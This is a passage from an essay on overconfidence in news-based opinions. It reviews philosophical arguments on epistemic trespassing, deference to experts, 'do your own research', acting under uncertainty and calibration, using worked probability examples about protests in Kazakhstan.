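None of these trials tested a remedy on ordinary readers who had just met a subject in the news. Recent experiments with real information, such as Altay and colleagues' 2025 study of following news accounts and Yu and colleagues' 2026 comparison of chatbots and search engines, measured learning or certainty but did not try to reduce overconfidence. A trial could show people a story on the day it broke and randomly assign some to list unknowns or look for comparable past cases. Everyone would then give probabilities for facts in the story and for events over the next month. If the remedy lowered confidence in the forecasts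 but not in the facts, it would be correcting overconfidence and not just making people more hesitant.

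## Arguments about when a firm opinion is justified

Experiments can show that someone is more confident than accurate, but not whether she should have formed an opinion at all or how much she should defer to people who know more. Philosophers have argued about both questions, and some of their advice would rule out most conversations about the news.

### Judging outside one's field

Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, gives that name to people who are competent in one field but pass judgement in another where they are not. The chemist Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes, then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could cure colds and treat diseases such as cancer. Medical researchers tested the claim and found no such benefits. For Ballantyne, experts need enough of the relevant evidence and enough skill to interpret it. The argument for restraint runs roughly as follows:

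1. Answering a question reliably takes a certain body of evidence and certain skills.
2. The trespasser knows that she lacks some of them.
3. She therefore has reason to think that she did not reach her answer reliably.
4. She therefore has reason to be less confident, unless she can show that her case is an exception.

The conclusion limits only how confident people should be. Ballantyne thinks they may investigate whatever they like, and that investigating a question is often better than adopting an opinion on it.

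A trespasser might claim to be an exception because her skills carry over to the new field, and sometimes they do. In a 1941 experiment, schoolboys shot at an underwater target, and those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the depth changed. But children in Brazil who did sums easily while selling corn and peanuts in the street could not solve similar ones on paper. Ballantyne concludes that people should doubt their skills will transfer unless they have a good record in the new field.

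Ballantyne's paper sets aside people with no special expertise in anything. However, *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf* (Ballantyne and Dunning, 2018) counts untrained novices as trespassers too. The argument seems to apply at least as well to the reader in the Kazakhstan example, who has no professional skills to carry over.

The blog post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* objects that Ballantyne never explains who gets to assign territory to experts, and overlooks the good that trespassers do. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger apologised for trespassing in a 1944 book on biology, which later inspired several of the scientists who worked out the structure of DNA. This is a better defence of trespassing than of confidence, because a bold idea can help a science even if the person who proposes it has no right to be sure of it. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think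 that relevant skills and evidence excuse trespassers more often than most philosophers allow, provided they also know whom to take seriously in the new field, which a newcomer is unlikely to know.

### Leaving politics alone

*In Praise of Passivity* (Huemer, 2012) extends the case for restraint from opinions to actions. Huemer argues that voters, activists and leaders are often ignorant of basic facts, and that even experts understand little about how society works. He says people who interfere with something they don't precisely understand are likely to do more harm than good. He concludes that voters, activists and leaders should very often stop trying to solve social problems, and compares them to medieval doctors, whose remedies mostly failed or hurt the patient.

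The weak premise is the one about harm. Suppose a policy has a probability p of doing an amount of good b, and otherwise does an amount of harm h. It is worth trying if

p > h / (b + h)

If a policy's possible harm equals its possible good, any chance of success over 50% is enough. If the harm would be three times as large as the good, the chance of success must exceed 75%. Ignorance is a reason to doubt that the chance is high, but people can also reduce the possible harm by trying a policy on a small scale first. They don't always need a precise understanding of how something works, either. Edward Jenner tested vaccination against smallpox in 1796, long before anyone knew what a virus was.

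Huemer's advice may also seem to favour keeping every existing policy. The economist Bryan Caplan replies in a blog post, also called *In Praise of Passivity*, that trying to solve society's problems *is* the status quo. That is fair, but abolishing a long-standing policy has unpredictable effects too, so an ignorant voter has reason to be as wary of abolishing sanctions as of imposing them. Huemer holds that only simple, uncontroversial political claims are reliable, but the claim that most interventions do harm is itself a disputed theory about how society works.

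Huemer also thinks people have too little motive to learn about politics. In *Why (Most) Political Ignorance is Rational and Why it Matters* (Cato Unbound, 2013), the legal scholar Ilya Somin defends a similar view against the political theorist Jeffrey Friedman. Friedman believes voters are ignorant because they think that society is simple and that they already know enough. His explanation fits instant experts better, because someone who had knowingly decided that learning about Kazakhstan wasn't worth the effort would have no reason to feel certain about it.

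### Answering "I don't know"

Karnofsky, in *Gell-Mann Earworms*, recommends a milder form of restraint. The title plays on "Gell-Mann amnesia", the novelist Michael Crichton's name for the common lapse of a reader who finds an article on her own subject full of mistakes, then turns the page and trusts the foreign news. Karnofsky thinks most articles are underinformed, biased or written mainly to entertain, and that understanding any issue takes more time than most issues deserve. Karnofsky therefore recommends studying a few subjects deeply and considering oneself ignorant of the rest. When asked about the latest story by family, Karnofsky tries to answer "I don't know" before offering some opinions for fun.

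Errors in news articles are a weaker objection to firm opinions than they seem. A newspaper that gets physics wrong may still report elections well, and flawed coverage can inform people. In Altay and colleagues' experiment, following news accounts for two weeks made people's beliefs more accurate.

"I don't know" is also a poor forecast if it means 50%. Suppose that governments facing mass protests survive the month 95% of the time. Someone who knows nothing else about Kazakhstan but forecasts 95% can expect a Brier score of 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05, while someone who says 50% will score 0.25 (lower is better). Saying 50% is not modest either, because it raises the estimated chance that the government will fall from 5% to 50%. A cautious newcomer should move their estimate towards the usual rate instead.

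Saying "I don't know" is easier to defend as a habit of conversation. People who shared an article under their own names came to think they knew more about its subject, and someone who starts with "I don't know" has not publicly presented themselves as knowledgeable. Nobody seems to have tested whether the habit keeps people's confidence down.

### Deferring to experts

Someone who shouldn't trust her own judgement can adopt an expert's. Levy (2022), in *Do your own research!*, argues that on any question that requires expertise, people who accept the experts' consensus will be right more often than people who weigh the evidence themselves. The main premise is that expertise is very narrow. If even a historian of Renaissance Italy may be unable to assess claims about the baroque, a layperson comparing accounts of why the Twin Towers collapsed has little chance of spotting a subtle error.

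Levy claims only that deferring to experts usually does no worse than relying on one's own judgment, and often does much better. The advantage may be small in politics, since Tetlock's experts made forecasts that were little better inside their specialties than outside them. On the first day of a crisis, there may be no expert consensus to defer to.

A more basic problem, which goes back to Plato, is that a novice has to work out who the experts are. *Misplaced trust in expertise* argues that many people who believe falsehoods about vaccines do trust experts, but the wrong ones. The share of American adults with a good deal of confidence in scientists hardly changed between 2016 (76%) and 2021 (77%). Checking qualifications would help a novice rule out some of those who spread false claims about vaccines, such as the film producer Del Bigtree, who had no medical training. But others had excellent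 credentials, including Luc Montagnier, who shared the 2008 Nobel Prize in medicine.

A calculation shows how much this matters. Let real experts be right 90% of the time and unreliable ones 20%, while a novice who judges for herself is right 55% of the time. If she picks a real expert with probability s, deferring will make her right with probability

0.9s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.2 + 0.7s

Trusting her chosen expert beats her own judgement only if she picks well more than 50% of the time. If she picks well 80% of the time, she will be right 76% of the time, so she should be 76% confident in what the expert tells her, not 90%. The example also conflicts with Levy's view that relying on one's own judgement does no better than trusting even an unreliable authority. That may hold for honest authorities who make mistakes, but someone who attracts followers by contradicting the consensus can easily do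 worse than a guess.

Levy argues that novices can't identify experts on their own and must rely on universities, scientific bodies and the rest of civil society to do it for them. Levy admits that this begs the question against anyone who distrusts those institutions, and that the institutions can fail, as when Soviet science endorsed Trofim Lysenko's false theories of heredity for political reasons. In a reply to critics, Levy also accepts that deference works only if it is critical.

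Some people who dismiss specialists may be deferring to somebody else. Levy (2019), in *Due deference to denialism*, points out that nearly everyone is overconfident, so overconfidence alone can't explain why some people reject scientific findings and others accept them. Levy thinks the difference depends mainly on whom people regard as competent and well-meaning. Once a subject becomes politically contested, merely stating a scientific claim can make the speaker seem untrustworthy to the other side.

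### "Do your own research"

People who distrust official experts often tell others to do their own research. Ballantyne, Celniker and Dunning (2022), in *Do Your Own Research*, trace the slogan at least as far back as the American conspiracy theorist Bill Cooper, and note that Descartes gave rather similar advice.

Ballantyne and colleagues count research as competent only if its method would give the right answer often enough and the researcher isn't ignoring signs that it might mislead her. Someone who sees drops on her window and concludes that it is raining has not researched the question competently if she knows that her neighbour's sprinkler often hits the glass. People learn to research a subject well with the help of teachers, feedback and tools, which they call *scaffolding*. Without it, more research can make matters worse. Amateur mathematicians have spent decades looking for a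 way to divide any given angle into three equal parts with only a compass and an unmarked straightedge, although Pierre Wantzel proved in the nineteenth century that no such method exists.

Ballantyne and colleagues recommend *humble inquiry* rather than telling people to stop. A person first asks whether she is competent to answer a question, then decides how to proceed. This requires her to judge her own competence, which Dunning thinks novices do badly. McIntosh's survey offers some hope, because people who knew less about viruses and vaccines were also less confident. In a 2022 essay for the *New York Times*, Ballantyne and Dunning put part of the burden on experts, who must show that they deserve trust. They concede that outsiders often have legitimate complaints, such as about officials' early advice that people didn't need masks against COVID-19.

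Levy thinks the danger applies to everyone outside their own narrow field, not only to beginners, but sees benefits in lay research. AIDS activists who learned the language of virology gained influence over how scientists studied the disease. Levy also has no objection to *shallow research*, which means reading mainstream sources to find out whom to believe. In Levy's view, people who examine the evidence themselves should do so to understand the experts' view, not to check it, just as a pupil whose school experiment contradicts a law of physics is right to assume the experiment went wrong.

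Levy calls this attitude dogmatic, but it can be reasonable. Suppose a novice is 95% sure of the official account of some event. Because she is unskilled, her attempts to confirm it would fail 90% of the time if it were true and 95% if it were false. One failure should lower her confidence only to 94.7%. Ten independent failures would lower it to about 92%, so contrary evidence can still add up, as Levy says it should.

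Someone who starts out 95% sure of a conspiracy theory can use the same reasoning, blaming every failure to confirm it on her own lack of skill. Dogmatic inquiry protects whatever a person believed at the start, so it helps only those who had deferred to the right people.

Blanchard (2023), in *Playing the Expert*, imagines two laypeople arguing about whether COVID-19 came from an animal or a laboratory. Each memorises a favourite expert's arguments and uses them against the other, which Blanchard calls "epistemic cosplay". If they are only reciting arguments, doing so fluently should not make either of them more confident than they already were in the expert.

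### Acting without being sure

Nobody is an expert on everything an election decides, so citizens have to vote on some questions without expertise. Hannon (2020) argues in *Why no vote is deplorable* that it is undemocratic to say voters have a duty to make "rational" or "educated" choices. But a right to vote doesn't justify certainty. A voter can choose a candidate while thinking there is a 55% chance that the candidate's policies are better, and her vote will count as much as that of someone who is certain.

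People often have to choose between acting fully and not acting at all, even when they are only partly confident. Imagine a man in Almaty who thinks there is a 20% chance of fighting in his street. Suppose escaping the fighting would do him nine times as much good as an unnecessary journey would do him harm. Under the formula for policies, he should leave whenever the chance exceeds 1/(9 + 1), or 10%, so he should pack at once even though he thinks the street will probably stay quiet. An observer who saw only the packing might assume he was sure the fighting would come, and take him for an instant expert.

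Most news readers face no such deadline. The woman who insisted over dinner that Kazakhstan's government would fall had nothing to decide that evening and would have lost nothing by waiting for more reports. So the need to act excuses fewer quick opinions than it might seem to.

One reason for a newcomer to speak is that silence leaves the discussion to whoever is most certain. Tentative opinions can also be valuable when combined. If 101 people each have a 55% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If everyone with less than 90% confidence kept quiet, the group would lose most of this information. But if all 101 had read the same mistaken article, they could all be wrong. Newcomers therefore help most when they form their views separately and say how unsure they are.

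### What calibration permits

Calibration allows a person to have an opinion on any subject, as long as her confidence is no higher than her accuracy. If half of the statements in a quiz about Kazakhstan are true, someone who knows nothing about the country and gives each a 50% chance of being true is perfectly calibrated. Her answers may not be much use to others, but they don't overstate what she knows.

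Calibration can't settle questions of value either. Suppose Ruth and Omar are both well calibrated, and both think sanctions have a 60% chance of shortening a crackdown. Ruth thinks success would do as much good as failure would do harm, so she supports sanctions at anything above 50%. Omar gives more weight to the poor families who would suffer if sanctions failed, so he would support them only at 75% or higher. They disagree firmly, and no forecast will show which of them is right. A person can also be sure that shooting peaceful protesters is wrong without knowing anything about Kazakhstan, but that gives her no reason to be sure about the factual question of whether soldiers there shot any yesterday.

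### Scepticism about other people

These arguments for modesty are easier to apply to other people than to oneself. In *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality, recalls telling his mother that when experts say they are 99% confident, they are right only about 70% of the time. He hastily added that she should be just as sceptical of herself. She replied that this was great and she would use it all the time. He also describes an acquaintance who cited experts' overconfidence as a reason to ignore them, then offered an elaborate forecast of his own.

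"You're just an instant expert" is what Yudkowsky calls a *fully general counterargument*, an objection that a person can raise against any claim without examining it. Even if it is true of the speaker, it doesn't show that the speaker is wrong. Tomas Pueyo, for example, had no training in epidemiology when he warned that COVID-19 infections far outnumbered confirmed cases.

Yudkowsky's evidence that learning about biases does harm is mostly anecdotal. He also cites Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, who found that politically knowledgeable people were more inclined than others to favour arguments for their own side, but their research concerns knowledge of politics, not of biases. The training in the forecasting tournament included warnings about overconfidence, and it made people better calibrated. Those forecasters had to apply the warnings to their own predictions and were scored on them,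 whereas Yudkowsky's mother was planning to apply the warnings she had heard to other people's predictions.
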